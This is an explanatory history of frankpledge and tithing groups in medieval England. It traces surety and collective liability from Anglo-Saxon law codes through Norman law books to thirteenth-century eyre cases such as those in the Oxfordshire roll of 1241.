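# Frankpledge and Tithing Groups in Medieval England

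## What frankpledge was, and the institutions around it

Frankpledge was a system of compulsory group surety in medieval England. Most males over twelve had to belong to a tithing, led by a chief pledge or tithingman. A tithing was a group of about ten men or, in some regions, a whole village. If a member was accused of a serious crime and did not come to court, the king's judges fined the group. The system grew out of older English customs after the Norman Conquest of 1066, worked most fully in the thirteenth century, and decayed in the fourteenth and fifteenth. Women, clergy and richer free men were not included, and the system did not at first reach Wales or eight counties in the north and along the borders.

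A killing at Chalgrove, a village south-east of Oxford, shows how the rule worked. Some time after 1235, Walter son of Adam hit Henry le Harper on the head with a stick. Henry died and Walter fled. Henry's widow, Joan, pursued the case in the county court, which outlawed Walter. Twelve jurors from the district reported the death to the king's judges at Oxford in April 1241. *The Oxfordshire Eyre, 1241* (Cooper, 1989) gives the clerk's short record in English. Walter had no goods for the king to seize. He had belonged to the tithing of Adam Blacberd of Chalgrove, "so in mercy", which meant that the tithing owed the king a money penalty. The village also owed a penalty because it had failed to chase him. The neighbourhood owed a further charge because nobody had come forward to prove that Henry was English.

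The tithing paid because Walter was missing. Nobody in the entry accuses Adam Blacberd's men of helping him or of knowing what he would do, but they had a duty to the king to produce Walter in court, and they had not done so. Two other entries in the same roll support this. William Yve, the reeve (estate overseer) of Stoke, fled after a theft of malt. The jurors suspected him of no other theft, the judges said he could come home if he wished, and witnesses later said he had run because he could not balance his accounts. His tithing was still in mercy, "since he fled". William at Well, by contrast, was in court when the jurors declared that they suspected him of many thefts. The judges sent him to hang, and his entry does not mention a tithing.

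### A kingdom without police

Thirteenth-century England had thirty-nine counties, or shires. In most of them the king's chief officer was the sheriff, who collected revenue, presided over the county court and was responsible for arresting criminals. Each shire was divided into hundreds, districts with their own courts and bailiffs. Wiltshire had about forty hundreds at the time of the Geld Rolls, an eleventh-century tax record, according to British History Online's *The King's government in the Middle Ages*. Their number and boundaries later changed, partly because settlers were clearing woodland at the county's edges. Below the hundred was the vill, a village or township that had legal duties as a body. The manor was a lord's estate, with its own court, and its boundaries often did not match those of any vill. A villager might therefore answer to his lord in the manor court about rent,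 and to the king through a different court about a corpse in the road.

None of these officials commanded a police force. According to a 1221 roll in the collection *Judicial Records (1220-83)*, Thomas son of Hubert killed Robert Wood at Spernal in Warwickshire and then kept walking from his house to work his fields. No one arrested him until the day before the judges arrived. When a body was found, a coroner held an inquest. According to Saddleworth Historical Society's *SHS Bulletin* (2016), every male over twelve from four or more neighbouring townships attended, the jurors named a killer if they could, and the sheriff or the hundred bailiff was to make the arrest. After that, nothing more happened until the king's judges next came to the county.

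The people in these records were either free or villeins. A villein was an unfree tenant who owed labour to his lord, could not leave the manor without permission, and could not defend his land in the king's court, because in law the land was his lord's. Officials had left Thomas's land at Spernal alone for that reason. Neighbours could not always tell whether a man was free. In 1241 Emma of Drayton claimed a widow's share of land, and the bishop of Lincoln replied that her husband Gilbert had held it as a villein all his life. A jury decided that he had held it freely. The distinction mattered much less for frankpledge, since tithings included both villeins and ordinary free men.

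A felony was a grave crime such as homicide, robbery or serious theft, for which a convicted man could hang and lose his goods to the king. If he did not come to answer, the county court called his name at one session after another and finally outlawed him, which stripped him of the law's protection. This process was slow. In January 1266 Richard of Eltisley accused William Moring of knocking him down with a willow stick and biting his finger so badly that Richard thought himself maimed. William missed the next two sessions at Bedford at which the court called him, and came to the one after that. Lesser failings, by individuals or groups, led to a money penalty called an amercement. The clerk recorded the party as "in mercy", meaning at the king's mercy, and the amount was then set according to the offence and the offender's means. Magna Carta in 1215 left that judgement to honest neighbours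 under oath.

The eyre was a circuit of royal judges who sat in each county in turn. Eyres came almost every year in the late twelfth century, but by the middle of the thirteenth they were roughly seven years apart. When William of York and his three colleagues sat at Oxford in 1241, they had to hear every crown plea (a case of serious crime or of damage to the king's rights) since 1235. A tithing might thus pay in 1241 for a man who had fled five years earlier. Each hundred sent twelve jurors, who answered a written list of questions and privately handed in the names of people they suspected. Cooper counts 63 accused people in the roll who had fled, and 26 more who had taken refuge in a church and sworn to leave the kingdom for good. Of the cases that reached a verdict, 32 ended in acquittal and 3 in hanging. Because the accused was typically absent, the judges then asked who should have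 brought him to court.

### Four liabilities that look alike

Medieval courts held people liable for other people's acts in several ways, and the clerks' shorthand makes them easy to mix up. The oldest and simplest was surety for one named person. A surety, also called a pledge or in Old English a *borh*, answered for somebody's appearance in court or good conduct and paid if that person failed. After intruders killed Thomas of Englefield in his house, officials required his daughter Alice to find sureties that she would come before the judges. Hugh Young of Shiplake and Roger at le Riding stood for her. She did not come, and all three were in mercy, meaning liable to a money penalty. This obligation covered one person on one occasion, and it could cover a woman, although no woman belonged to a tithing. Accusers also needed sureties, who paid if the accuser dropped the case.

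Frankpledge differed from ordinary surety because it was standing and compulsory. Each member of a tithing was liable for all the others before anyone had done anything, and no one chose the others case by case. The same ten men could also be bound as ordinary sureties. When Miles Kachepappe was a suspect in a fatal fight near Britwell, John Triete "and his whole tithing" in Berrick Salome guaranteed that he would appear. He failed to appear, and the whole group was in mercy (liable to a fine) because of that particular promise. He turned up later, and the jurors cleared him of the killing but added that he had started the fight.

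The vill answered for its own conduct as a community. It had to chase fleeing felons, report deaths to the county court, send men to inquests and leave bodies alone until the coroner came. Binham Priory's *1250 Crown Pleas General Eyre* reproduces a Norfolk roll in which the vills of Binham, Stiffkey, Dalling and Hindringham were all in mercy because they had buried Richard son of Roger the Archer before the coroner saw him, even though he had been crushed by a wall and no crime had taken place. A vill also paid if it had let a man live there outside any tithing. When John son of Adam of Hanborough, who had no tithing, killed his wife Gillian and fled, the judges held the village that had received him responsible. London's wards were in a similar position. London Record Society's *The London Eyre of 1276* (1976) records the case of Thomas de Cambridge, who killed another man's servant in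 Farringdon ward in 1263–4 and had been harboured there outside frankpledge.

Where the whole village was the tithing, it could owe both kinds of penalty, but the clerks still recorded them separately. Spernal was such a village. Besides Thomas, the dead man's widow had accused five others as accessories. The township admitted that they had lived there after the killing and that nobody had arrested them, so it was in mercy. It was in mercy again because they had since fled and were in its frankpledge. It had already incurred a penalty for failing to appear in court the first time.

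In the thirteenth century "murder" still meant a fine rather than a kind of killing. The hundred, or sometimes the vill, owed it when someone died there and no one could show that the dead person was English. The rule went back to the Norman kings' wish to protect their own followers in a hostile country. In one Bedfordshire eyre, the opening of which is in *Crown Pleas* (2023), one relative on the father's side and one on the mother's customarily testified to this "Englishry", only for male victims, and for accidents as well as killings. At Barford in that county, a brother and an uncle testified for Henry Colburn, who had gone out one night in August 1266 for a tankard of beer and whose mother found him stabbed to death in the morning. By the time of the 1241 Oxfordshire cases, the fine had very little to do with catching anybody. Englishry was proved only once there that year, and the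 fine fell due in twenty other cases, including that of Geoffrey of Haddon, who drowned at Eynsham and whose death nobody thought suspicious.

Some runaways had no tithing for a good reason. A householder answered in person for his mainpast, the dependants who lived and ate under his roof. When young Adam son of Robert of Chineham killed a girl with a stick, the judges amerced his father, because Adam was under age and belonged to his father's household. For a clergyman there was usually nobody to charge. After John son of Roger of Spain killed a woman named Felicia in London in 1238–9, the scribe noted in the roll (on British History Online) that John was not in frankpledge because he was a clerk, "therefore nothing". A layman with no attachments was in a worse position. Thomas of Lyminge, captured among robbers at St Albans, told the court in 1220 that he had no lord, no frankpledge and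 no pledge. He had already confessed to robbery before the abbot's court and would not accept a jury. The judges found "nothing in his favour" and ordered him to hang.

### Where the evidence comes from

Historians depend mainly on law codes for the centuries before 1066. *Maitland's Outlines of English Legal History* follows the series from the early kings of Kent to Ine of Wessex and then, after a gap of about two centuries, to Alfred. Tenth- and eleventh-century kings added the clauses on sureties and tithings. The codes are good evidence of what kings and their advisers wanted but poor evidence of what happened in villages, and for the early period there is seldom anything to check them against.

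Frankpledge first appears in the *Leges Henrici Primi* ("Laws of Henry I"), a private law book that an unknown writer compiled during Henry's reign, between about 1114 and 1118. *Britton*, a later private treatise, opens as if Edward I were addressing his subjects, and in its prologue the king declares that he has had the existing laws put into writing. Books like these explain how a rule was meant to work, which court records almost never do. But their writers also tidied up the rules, and some attributed the arrangements of their own day to earlier periods. Twelfth-century authors liked to trace frankpledge to Cnut, who had died in 1035.

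Eyre rolls record named men, named tithings and actual penalties, and most of what follows about the thirteenth century is based on them. Their survival is patchy. Judges had held half a dozen eyres in Oxfordshire before 1241, but the only surviving crown pleas from those visits are on a single membrane of 1235. Two rolls survive from 1241, made for different judges, and they differ in some details; the scrappier one often omits the last sentence of a case. The clerks also kept accounts. The London eyre of 1276 produced a plea roll of twenty membranes and a separate list of the resulting fines and amercements, both described on British History Online. The chronicler Matthew Paris complained that the judges of 1240–1 used justice as a pretext for raising endless money. Clerks had no reason to name a tithing that brought its man to court, so the rolls are full of tithings that failed to do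 so. The jurors also made mistakes. In 1241 they presented the killing of Ellis, doorkeeper to Maud de Gurnay, and named the people who had fled over it, but Ellis then came into court alive.

Manor court rolls record some of what the judges' clerks left out. Where a lord had the right to hold the view of frankpledge, the session that checked whether tithings were full, his steward's rolls can show year by year who led a tithing and who failed to join one. But lords began to keep such rolls about fifty years after the royal courts did (the abbot of Ramsey had them by 1239), and a run of rolls from one well-managed estate is little evidence of what happened on another.

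### A short chronology

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Tenth century | English kings require men to have sureties, and groups of ten appear in the laws. |
| 1020s | Cnut orders free men over twelve to belong to a hundred and a tithing. |
| 1066 onwards | The Norman kings impose the murder fine and make tithings answer for their members. |
| c. 1114–18 | The *Leges Henrici Primi* contains the first mention of frankpledge. |
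| 1166 | Henry II's Assize of Clarendon requires sworn accusations from every hundred and vill; the system of eyres begins. |
| 1217 | The reissue of Magna Carta limits what sheriffs may demand at the view. |
| 1294 | The Crown gives up regular eyres, apart from a brief revival in 1329–30. |
| 1348–9 | The Black Death speeds up movement between villages and weakens tithings already in decline. |
| Fifteenth century | Tithings survive in some places, while constables take over much of their work. |
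| Sixteenth century | Parish constables act under justices of the peace; some lords' courts still hold a view of frankpledge. |

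## Sureties and tithings before 1066

English kings had been legislating for three centuries to stop men accused of theft from fleeing, and judges at Oxford were still dealing with the problem in 1241. Tenth-century kings required men to have sureties and used tithings to chase thieves. Frankpledge later joined these two duties, but in the tenth century they fell on different people, and mainly lords and kinsmen had to pay.

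Editors cite the laws by king and number, following Felix Liebermann's edition of 1903–16, so "II Athelstan 2" is the second clause of Athelstan's second set of laws. Some of the texts are not royal decrees. III Athelstan is a letter to the king from the bishops and people of Kent, and VI Athelstan is the rulebook of an association in London.

### Athelstan and the lordless man

Athelstan, who reigned from 924 to 939 and was the first king to rule the whole of England, issued a set of laws between about 926 and 930, probably at Grately in Hampshire. Their main theme is theft, according to Kent Archaeological Society's *Æthelstan’s Grately Code, c.926-c.930*. Clause 2 of the code (II Athelstan 2) concerns "lordless men" from whom nobody could obtain justice. Such a man's kinsmen had to settle him where the law could reach him and find him a lord at a public meeting. If they did not produce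 him by an appointed day, he became an outlaw, and anyone who met him could kill him as a thief. Anyone who then harboured him owed the outlaw's wergeld (the price of a life, which varied with rank) unless they could clear themselves by oath.

Clause 8 of *II Aethelstan; or, the Grately Code* covers a landless man who takes service in another shire and then comes home. In the translation in Milestone Documents, a kinsman may take him in only "on condition that he brings him to justice if he commits any offence there". If he fails to do so, the kinsman pays the compensation. Kinsmen also had to stand surety for a convicted thief when he came out of prison and promise that he would never steal again.

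When the people of Kent wrote to accept the Grately decrees, they put the main burden of surety on lords. Every man was to "stand surety for his own men" (III Athelstan 7). A lord with too many men to control had to put a reeve over each estate, someone who had his trust and would trust the men. If the reeve did not dare trust one of them, that man had to find twelve of his own kindred to stand security for him.

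The courts needed lords because they had almost no way to make anyone come to court. A person with a claim could, with the court's permission, seize his opponent's cattle and hold them until he answered. If that failed, the court could only outlaw him. Pollock (1907), in *English Law before the Norman Conquest*, thought that outlawry "must have been enough to coerce most men who had anything to lose". A landless man might have no cattle to seize and no farm to lose, and he could look for work in the next shire. His lord had property and a fixed home, so the king could act against the lord. Pollock compares how the English of that period heard "lordless man" with how his own readers heard "rogue and vagabond".

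A lord who might have to pay for his men's thefts had good reason to dismiss bad ones, so the kings also had to regulate who could hire whom. Under V Athelstan 1, anyone who took on a man whom another lord had dismissed for misconduct owed the king 120 shillings and the former lord compensation. But a man who had cleared himself at a public meeting could serve any lord he liked. The Kentish letter adds that a lord could not stop a free man who had behaved well from looking for a new lord. Without this protection, the surety rules would have tied every dependant to his first lord.

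### The London peace-guild

VI Athelstan is the first text to describe groups of ten in detail. The bishops and reeves of London, with nobles and commoners of the district, drew it up for what they called their peace-guild, to supplement the king's decrees. They agreed to "count ten men together", with a chief man who made sure that the other nine paid and did what everyone had promised. Ten of these groups made up a hundred, which at this point was a count of members. The ten chief men and the official in charge of the hundred kept its money and recorded what they paid out and received.

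The guild's officials met once a month if they had time, perhaps when the casks were being filled, dined together and gave the leftovers away for the love of God. When a member died, each of the others gave a loaf for his soul and sang fifty psalms, or had them sung, within thirty days.

Every member contributed four pence a year. The same clause requires "his shilling" from everyone with property worth thirty pence, but exempts poor widows who had no land and nobody to work for them. A shilling was five pence in Wessex and four in Mercia, so the shilling could be the four-penny contribution in Mercian money or an extra payment. In return, the guild paid members for stolen animals at fixed rates, which the table compares with the four-penny contribution.

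| Stolen animal | Payment to the owner | Annual contributions needed to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Horse, if a good one | Half a pound (120 pence) | 30 |
| Ox | One mancus (30 pence) | 7½ |
| Cow | 20 pence | 5 |
| Pig | 10 pence | 2½ |
| Sheep | One shilling (4 or 5 pence) | 1 to 1¼ |

A stolen slave was worth half a pound, the same as a good horse. If a slave ran away and the members caught him, they stoned him to death, and the slave-owners among them paid a penny or a halfpenny each to make up his price.

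A member who lost an ox had three days to tell his neighbours. If he could point out a trail, every member who heard the summons had to help follow it. If the trail crossed into another shire, the reeve there had to follow it to the far boundary of his shire or pay for the animal himself. Once the trail gave out, the tithings sent men to continue the search, one from each tithing where people were few and one from every two tithings where they were many. Nobody could call off a search until every man with a horse had ridden out once. A man without a horse stayed behind and worked for the lord who rode in his place.

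If the owner had no trail to show, he swore with three neighbours that thieves had taken the ox within the last three days, and the guild paid him thirty pence. A full hundred members paid in 400 pence a year, enough for thirteen oxen, so this ox cost each of them less than a third of a penny. The owner still had to keep up the search and the lawsuit until the guild recovered its money from the thief. He was fined if he stopped, and the guild paid his expenses.

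Under the rule, the members killed any thief they caught who was over twelve years old and had stolen more than twelve pence' worth. The first man to strike the thief down earned twelve pence from the common fund. The members then took the thief's property. If he left goods worth 150 pence, thirty went first to pay for the ox, and his wife (if she was innocent), the king and the guild then received forty each.

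The arrangement resembled modern insurance. Members paid a small fixed sum, claimed compensation at set rates, and pursued thieves partly for the fund's benefit. The Londoners complained that careless men let their cattle wander because they had too much confidence in the peace, and that "many men bring impudent claims for compensation". The three-day limit and the neighbours' oath dealt with some of these problems.

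No clause makes the ten pay because one of them has stolen. If the ox thief was a member, his nine companions owed their ordinary contributions and their help in hunting him. They risked death only if they knowingly hid him or fought on his side, and then each answered for his own acts. The chief man answered for the others' dues, and a member who refused his share of the work owed thirty pence or an ox. These rules enforced discipline within the guild and gave nothing to the outside victim of a dishonest member.

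The Londoners did use sureties, but found them outside the tithings. A man with several convictions who then failed the ordeal, a test by hot iron or water that people took as God's verdict, could escape death if his kinsmen or his lord paid his wergeld and the full value of the stolen goods, and agreed to "stand surety for him henceforth". If he stole again, his kinsmen had to hand him back to the reeve for execution. The document contains both tithings and sureties but does not connect them.

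### From the Hundred Ordinance to Cnut

By the middle of the tenth century the tithing had a place in royal government. The Hundred Ordinance, which editors also print as I Edgar although nobody is sure which king issued it, refers back to a decree by King Edmund, who died in 946. The ordinance required the men of each hundred to meet every four weeks. When a thief had to be pursued urgently, the head of the hundred had to be told. He then alerted the heads of the tithings, and they all set out "where God may guide them". A man who neglected this duty owed thirty pence the first time, sixty the second and half a pound the third. The fourth time, he lost everything he had and became an outlaw.

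Patrick Wormald, a leading historian of early English law, pointed out to Hyams that the thirty pence here matches both the London fine for refusing to help and the amount of property that made a Londoner liable to contribute (Hyams 2001, *Feud and the State in Late Anglo-Saxon England*). Hyams finds the match "very suggestive", and the king's advisers may well have copied the London scheme. But thirty pence was also the London price of an ox, so it would have been an obvious fine anywhere.

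The ordinance gave the tithing's head a second task. Nobody could keep cattle of unknown origin unless the men of the hundred or the head of the tithing had witnessed how the owner got them. Both tasks concerned finding stolen animals and thieves. The king did not ask the tithing to guarantee anybody, and he dropped the London guild's compensation fund, so a farmer whose ox was stolen could now expect his neighbours to chase the thief but not to pay for the ox.

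Edgar, who ruled from 959 to 975, required every man to have a surety, who was to "hold him to every legal duty" (III Edgar 6). If the man did wrong and escaped, the surety bore the penalty the man would have faced. In a case of theft, a surety who caught the runaway within twelve months and handed him over got back what he had paid. In IV Edgar 3, as printed in *Dooms of Edgar (946-63)*, the king repeated that "every one, in borough or out of borough, shall be under surety". Athelstan had worried about lordless men, released thieves and servants with bad records, but Edgar extended the rule to people whom nobody suspected of anything. Each man still had to find his own surety.

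Æthelred II fixed what a surety had to pay in a code issued at Woodstock in about 997. Under I Æthelred 1, every free man had to have "a trustworthy surety" to hold him to his legal duties if anyone accused him. If the man fled to avoid the ordeal, his surety paid the accuser the value of the stolen goods and paid the man's wergeld to the lord who was entitled to his fines. The wergeld of an ordinary free man in Wessex was 200 shillings, or 1,000 pence. At the London price of 30 pence for an ox, the surety of a man who stole one and fled would have owed 1,030 pence, about thirty-four times the ox's value. A member of Athelstan's London guild had been liable for four or five pence a year, perhaps nine at most, and for joining a search on horseback.

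A poor man would have had trouble finding anyone to take on a debt like that for him. Æthelred's law also required each lord to stand surety for the men of his household. If one of them was accused and ran, the lord owed the man's wergeld to the king. A lord suspected of telling his man to run had to clear himself on oath, with five thegns (landed nobles, whose word counted for much more than a commoner's) swearing alongside him.

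If the whole neighbourhood distrusted a man, the king's reeve was to place him under surety so that his accusers could get justice. If the man could not find a surety, he was "to be slain and to lie in unconsecrated ground", in the translation quoted in Hudson's *Kings and Crime*. Æthelred made this rule and Cnut kept it. Burial outside the churchyard punished the soul as well as the body, and the man suffered it as much for having no friends as for anything a court had proved.

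Cnut, the Danish king who ruled England from 1016 to 1035, put the tithing and the surety into one clause, II Cnut 20, in the early 1020s. It required every free man over twelve to be "in a hundred and in a tithing" if he wished to keep the right to clear himself by oath and to have his killer owe a wergeld for him. A man who stayed outside lost the rights of a free man. Everyone, whether he had a home of his own or lived in another man's service, also had to be in a hundred and under surety, and his surety had to hold him and bring him to every legal duty. The next clause required everyone over twelve to swear not to be a thief or a thief's accomplice. Twelve was also the age above which the Londoners had been prepared to execute thieves.

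II Cnut 20 penalises the individual who fails to enrol. Cnut did not threaten to fine a tithing if a member vanished, and he did not state that the surety and the tithing were the same people. Historians dispute whether he meant them to be the same, and so whether his law already amounted to frankpledge. Lords remained sureties for their households, as under Æthelred. Cnut also complained that overbearing men defended their followers by calling them free or unfree, whichever made the case easier to win.

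### How far people obeyed

Hudson notes a long-running controversy over how far these texts were law for courts to enforce and how far they expressed ideals. Wormald did more than anyone to set its terms. In *The Making of English Law* (1999) he treated the tenth century as the formative period, with strong kings who regarded theft and violence as offences against themselves. But he also argued that kings put laws in writing partly because Christian and Roman rulers did so, and he found that records of disputes hardly ever cite the written codes. Hyams points out that Wormald had left his proof of the "actual efficacity of tenth-century government" for a later part of the work. Wormald died in 2004 before finishing it.

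Some of the best evidence for sureties comes from V Athelstan, issued at Exeter, in which the king admitted that people had not kept the peace as he wished and that "all the oaths, pledges, and sureties" given earlier had been "disregarded and violated". This suggests that men had given sureties, but that the sureties had not worked. Athelstan ordered the worst offenders to leave their home districts for good, with their families and property, and to go wherever he sent them. IV Athelstan describes these men as so rich, or from so powerful a kindred, that nobody could restrain them, and sureties were of little use when neighbours were afraid to accuse them.

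The Kentish letter and the London rulebook show that at least two groups of local leaders took the king's orders seriously enough to write back, and the Londoners spent their own money on the scheme. Later, at Whittlebury, Athelstan sent word that he thought it cruel to kill people so young and for such small thefts, as he had heard was happening everywhere. He raised the minimum age from twelve to fifteen, except for those who fought back or fled. He probably would not have softened the penalty if nobody had been carrying it out. Kent Archaeological Society's *Æthelstan modifies the penalties for theft (c.930-39)* explains that a scribe at some point added this order to the end of the London text. The Old English version of both the order and the London text survives only in *Textus Roffensis*, a twelfth-century manuscript from Rochester.

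Lambert (2009), in *Protection, Feud and Royal Power*, is more doubtful about how much any king controlled. He studies violence and finds that the main elements of feud changed little until 1066. A killing was a matter for the two families, who either took revenge or settled for compensation. He argues that historians have given kings too much credit for keeping order, and lords, churches and kindreds too little. The surety laws fit this view fairly well, since a king who makes lords and kinsmen pay for their own people is relying on power they already have.

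The London guild also fits Lambert's account, because its members behaved much like a kindred. They promised to stand together "both in friendship and in feud", and if a powerful family protected a thief, they would ride out against it in force with the local reeve. But kings claimed a larger role in dealing with theft than with killing. Drawing on Lambert's work, the Kent Archaeological Society reads Athelstan's laws as treating the suppression of thieves almost as a collective responsibility for the peace of the whole kingdom. Tithings were part of the law on theft, and the wording of the codes is consistent with people regularly using them against cattle thieves while families continued to settle killings between themselves.

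Records of individual cases are scarce and tend to involve the wealthy. Hudson quotes one from Edgar's reign, in which a man named Oslac was accused before the king and lost all his land. Oslac asked Bishop Æthelwold to intercede, and Edgar restored everything for a hundred mancuses, the price of a hundred oxen in the London tariff. Oslac had to borrow forty of the mancuses from the bishop. There is no surety or tithing in the account, but it comes from a record of the bishop's activities and includes Oslac's promise to give him land, so its writer was more interested in the property than in how the king's officers had got hold of Oslac.

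Much less evidence survives for ordinary people. The hundred courts, where sureties would have paid and heads of tithings would have reported, kept no written records, and the people who attended remembered the judgments instead. The London officials were supposed to write down every payment for a stolen ox or pig, but if they did, none of their accounts has survived.

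## How sureties and tithings were joined after the Norman Conquest

After William of Normandy took the kingdom in 1066, he told the English that they would keep the law of Edward the Confessor (reigned 1042–1066). No decree survives in which William or his sons made tithings answer for their members, so historians work from three law books that unknown writers compiled in the first half of the twelfth century. The Ten Articles, which their compiler ascribed to William, describe sureties who pay for a runaway but do not mention tithings. The *Leges Henrici Primi* describe tithings and a regular check on their membership, but the chapter on them mentions no payment. The *Leges Edwardi Confessoris* ("Laws of Edward the Confessor") include both tithings and payment, and set out step by step what a tithing had to do when a member fled.

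### Free men and their sureties

The chronicler Roger de Hoveden copied a version of the Ten Articles into his *Annals* under the year 1180, when Henry II put Ranulf de Glanville at the head of his administration. The clause that editors number 8 required every man who "shall assert himself to be free", in Henry Riley's 1853 translation, to have a surety who could produce him for trial. If he ran away, his sureties had to pay the amount claimed and prove that they had taken no part in any fraud over his escape.

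The terms were much lighter than Æthelred II's. The sureties of a man who stole an ox and fled owed the thirty pence it was worth, without the wergeld that had brought the total to 1,030 pence under Æthelred. The clause also refers to one surety holding the man and more than one paying for him. This may suggest that a group now acted as surety, but the evidence is weak because the compiler did not mention how many sureties a man needed or who chose them. The wording would fit either nine neighbours or a father and two cousins.

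It is also unclear whether the compiler thought the rule on sureties was new. Just before it, William orders everyone to observe King Edward's laws, with the additions he has made for the benefit of the English. Just after it, he orders people to attend the hundred and county courts as earlier kings had laid down. The rule could be one of William's additions or one of Edward's laws.

### Counting the tithings

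By the reign of Henry I (1100–1135), the hundred was checking that men had joined tithings. Chapter 8 of the *Leges Henrici*, as translated in *Excerpts from the "Laws of Henry I"*, required all free men to attend an especially full session of their hundred twice a year to find out, among other things, "whether the tithings are full". The tenth man in each tithing had charge of the other nine, and one of the better men of the district, with the title of alderman, had charge of the whole hundred. The court otherwise met every month, and lesser men could miss most of its sessions.

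The *Excerpts* warns that the *Leges Henrici* is "often obscure or inaccurate". The writer of the *Leges* borrowed heavily from older laws. Wormald (1996) pointed out in *Maitland and Anglo-Saxon Law* that the passage on tithings in the *Leges* refers to Cnut's rule that everyone over twelve must be in a hundred and a tithing, and that the writer went straight on to Cnut's rules about lords standing surety for their men. But Cnut had left it to each man to join, and his clause on tithings did not provide for a count. In the *Leges*, the hundred did the counting, at a session that later became the view of frankpledge. The writer also put a new Latin phrase, *plegium liberale* or "free pledge", beside Cnut's word "tithing", and this phrase is the earliest surviving mention of frankpledge.

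### What the nine had to do when the tenth fled

The *Leges Edwardi* claims to record a recital of English law in 1070, the fourth year of William's reign. According to the text, twelve men from every county had sworn to tell the king their customs without omitting or adding anything. Most historians think this scene was invented. The text also discusses a tax that William's son William Rufus took from the Church, but Rufus did not become king until 1087. Riley noticed the problem and bracketed the tax passage as a later insertion.

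According to Hoveden's version of chapter 20, all men in every vill in the kingdom had to belong to tithings, groups of ten in which the other nine would make any offender put his offence right. If he fled, the nine had thirty-one days to find him. If they did, they took him before the king's justice, who had the loss made good at once out of the offender's property. If he offended again, he was punished bodily, probably by mutilation, since in the Ten Articles William forbids hanging and allows blinding and castration instead.

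If the thirty-one days ran out, the head of the tithing could try to clear it by oath. He chose two of the best men from his own tithing and, if he could get them, the head and two of the best men from each of the three nearest tithings. The twelve men, including himself, swore that his tithing was innocent of the theft and of the thief's escape.

Nine of the twelve swearers came from outside, so a tithing could not clear itself by having its own members vouch for one another. It needed neighbours willing to risk their souls on an oath that might be false, and they could refuse if they suspected that the thief was hiding with relatives. They also had some reason to help, since their three tithings did not share the cost if the oath failed and any of them might need the same help the following year.

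A tithing that could not find the required swearers had to pay. The money came first from the property of the man who had fled, and the tithing owed the rest. If thirty pence was due and he had left a cow worth twenty, the nine remaining men owed ten pence, a little over a penny each. The king's justice fixed the amount, and the tithing accounted to him for it. Even after paying in full, the nine had to swear by themselves that they were not guilty, and that if they ever caught the man they would bring him to the justice or report where he was.

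In the Ten Articles, sureties had to pay and also clear themselves of fraud. In the *Leges Edwardi* the oath came first, and a tithing that swore it successfully owed nothing, so a tithing paid for a missing man only if its neighbours would not vouch for it. The judges at Oxford in 1241 were harsher, and amerced one tithing after another for an absent member without recording any such oath. The surviving rolls of the king's courts begin only in the 1190s, too late to show whether anyone had ever sworn the oath. The writer of the *Leges Edwardi* may have described a real procedure that the royal judges later dropped, or one he thought ought to exist.

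Archbishops, bishops, earls and barons had a separate arrangement, under which they kept their knights, butlers, cooks, bakers and other servants in their own pledge. If neighbours accused one of these servants, his lord had to make him answer in the lord's own court. Æthelred and Cnut had already made lords sureties for their households, and thirteenth-century judges still applied the rule under the name mainpast.

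### "Peace-pledge" and "free pledge"

In Old English *frith* meant peace, so a *frithborh* was a *borh*, or pledge, that somebody would keep the peace. According to the usual explanation, people slurred the first part of the word, and writers of Latin and French took it for "free". The whole word became *plegium liberale* or *liberum plegium* in Latin and *franc plege* in French, and frankpledge is an English spelling of the French. Hoveden's chapter has both forms. Its heading has "Frithborg", but the text gives the English name as "Freoborger" and the title of the group's head as "Freoborger heofod".

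The mistake was easy to make because Cnut and the compiler of the Ten Articles had both connected sureties with a man's claim to be free. It has misled readers ever since, as frankpledge gave its members no particular freedom and in time included villeins.

Historians cannot date the institution by its English or French name. The English name suggests that the Normans found the institution already in England, but English villagers would also have given an English name to something the Normans had just set up. The kings from Athelstan to Cnut wrote of a *borh* and of a tithing, but none of them used the compound English name. As for the French name, F. W. Maitland, the historian of English law, thought that French did not secure its place in English legal language until Henry II's reign, nearly a century after Hastings (Hudson (1996), in *Maitland and Anglo-Norman Law*).

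### The murder fine

Historians who credit the Normans with frankpledge often point to the murder fine, which William's government certainly enforced. In the Ten Articles, William takes everyone who came to England with him, or after him, under his protection. If someone killed one of them and escaped, a lord owed forty-six marks of silver, and the hundred paid whatever his property could not cover. At 160 pence to the mark, the fine was 7,360 pence, or about 245 oxen at the tenth-century London price. Frenchmen who had settled in England under Edward the Confessor and paid their share of local taxes came under English law instead.

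The three law books agree on the sum and disagree on almost everything else.

| Law book | Time allowed to hand over the killer | Who paid first | Who made up the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten Articles | 15 days | A lord (the wording leaves it unclear whether the victim's or the killer's) | The hundred |
| *Leges Henrici* | 7 days | The manor, if the killing was discovered in a house, hall or enclosure | The hundred |
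| *Leges Edwardi* | 8 days, then a month and a day to search | The vill where the body lay | The hundred |

In the later two books the king took forty marks and the dead man's relatives six. Six marks was worth 960 pence, close to the 1,000-pence wergeld of an ordinary free man in Wessex, so the family received about what English custom would have given it, and the king's forty marks were the new burden. In the *Leges Edwardi* the money went under a baron's seal to the king's treasurer. He returned it if the killer turned up within a year and a day, so the villagers still had a reason to look for the killer after paying.

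The *Leges Henrici* also sets out who paid the murder fine according to where the body lay. The whole hundred paid if it was in open fields, both territories if it was on a boundary, and the owner of the adjoining land if it was on the king's highway. The hundred could escape the fine if twelve of its better men swore that the dead man was not French, whereas the Bedfordshire judges of the 1260s required only two of his relatives to swear to it.

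The argument linking the fine to frankpledge rests on motive. Maitland, as Hudson notes, stressed how few the conquerors were. They lived among people who might well hide a man who had killed one of them, and a fine on the whole district made hiding him expensive. Frankpledge did the same for named suspects, since the tithing became liable once a particular man had fled, while the fine could also fall on a district where nobody knew who the killer was.

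But the *Leges Edwardi* trace the murder fine to Cnut. Their writer explains that after conquering England, Cnut sent his army home at the request of the English barons, who became sureties for the safety of the Danes he kept with him. If an Englishman killed one of these Danes and fled, the fine was due. The story may have been invented to make a hated charge look old and English, but some modern historians accept it and think that William revived what Cnut had begun. Cnut was also a foreign conqueror with a small following to protect, and his law put every free man over twelve in a tithing. Anyone who explains frankpledge by a conqueror's fears therefore has to consider Cnut as well as William. The explanation is also incomplete, because chapter 20 does not mention French victims and would have applied in the same way when one English villager robbed another.

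### Cnut's law or a Norman measure

*Dooms of Canute (1020-34)* summarizes the disagreement in a note to Cnut's clause on tithings. Liebermann and historians who followed him held that Cnut's tithing was already a group of ten men who stood surety for one another. Others held that the Normans introduced that system as a police measure, and that Cnut's tithing was a territory, as it had been under Edgar. For this second view, the note cites W. A. Morris's *The Frankpledge System* (1910), which it calls cogent.

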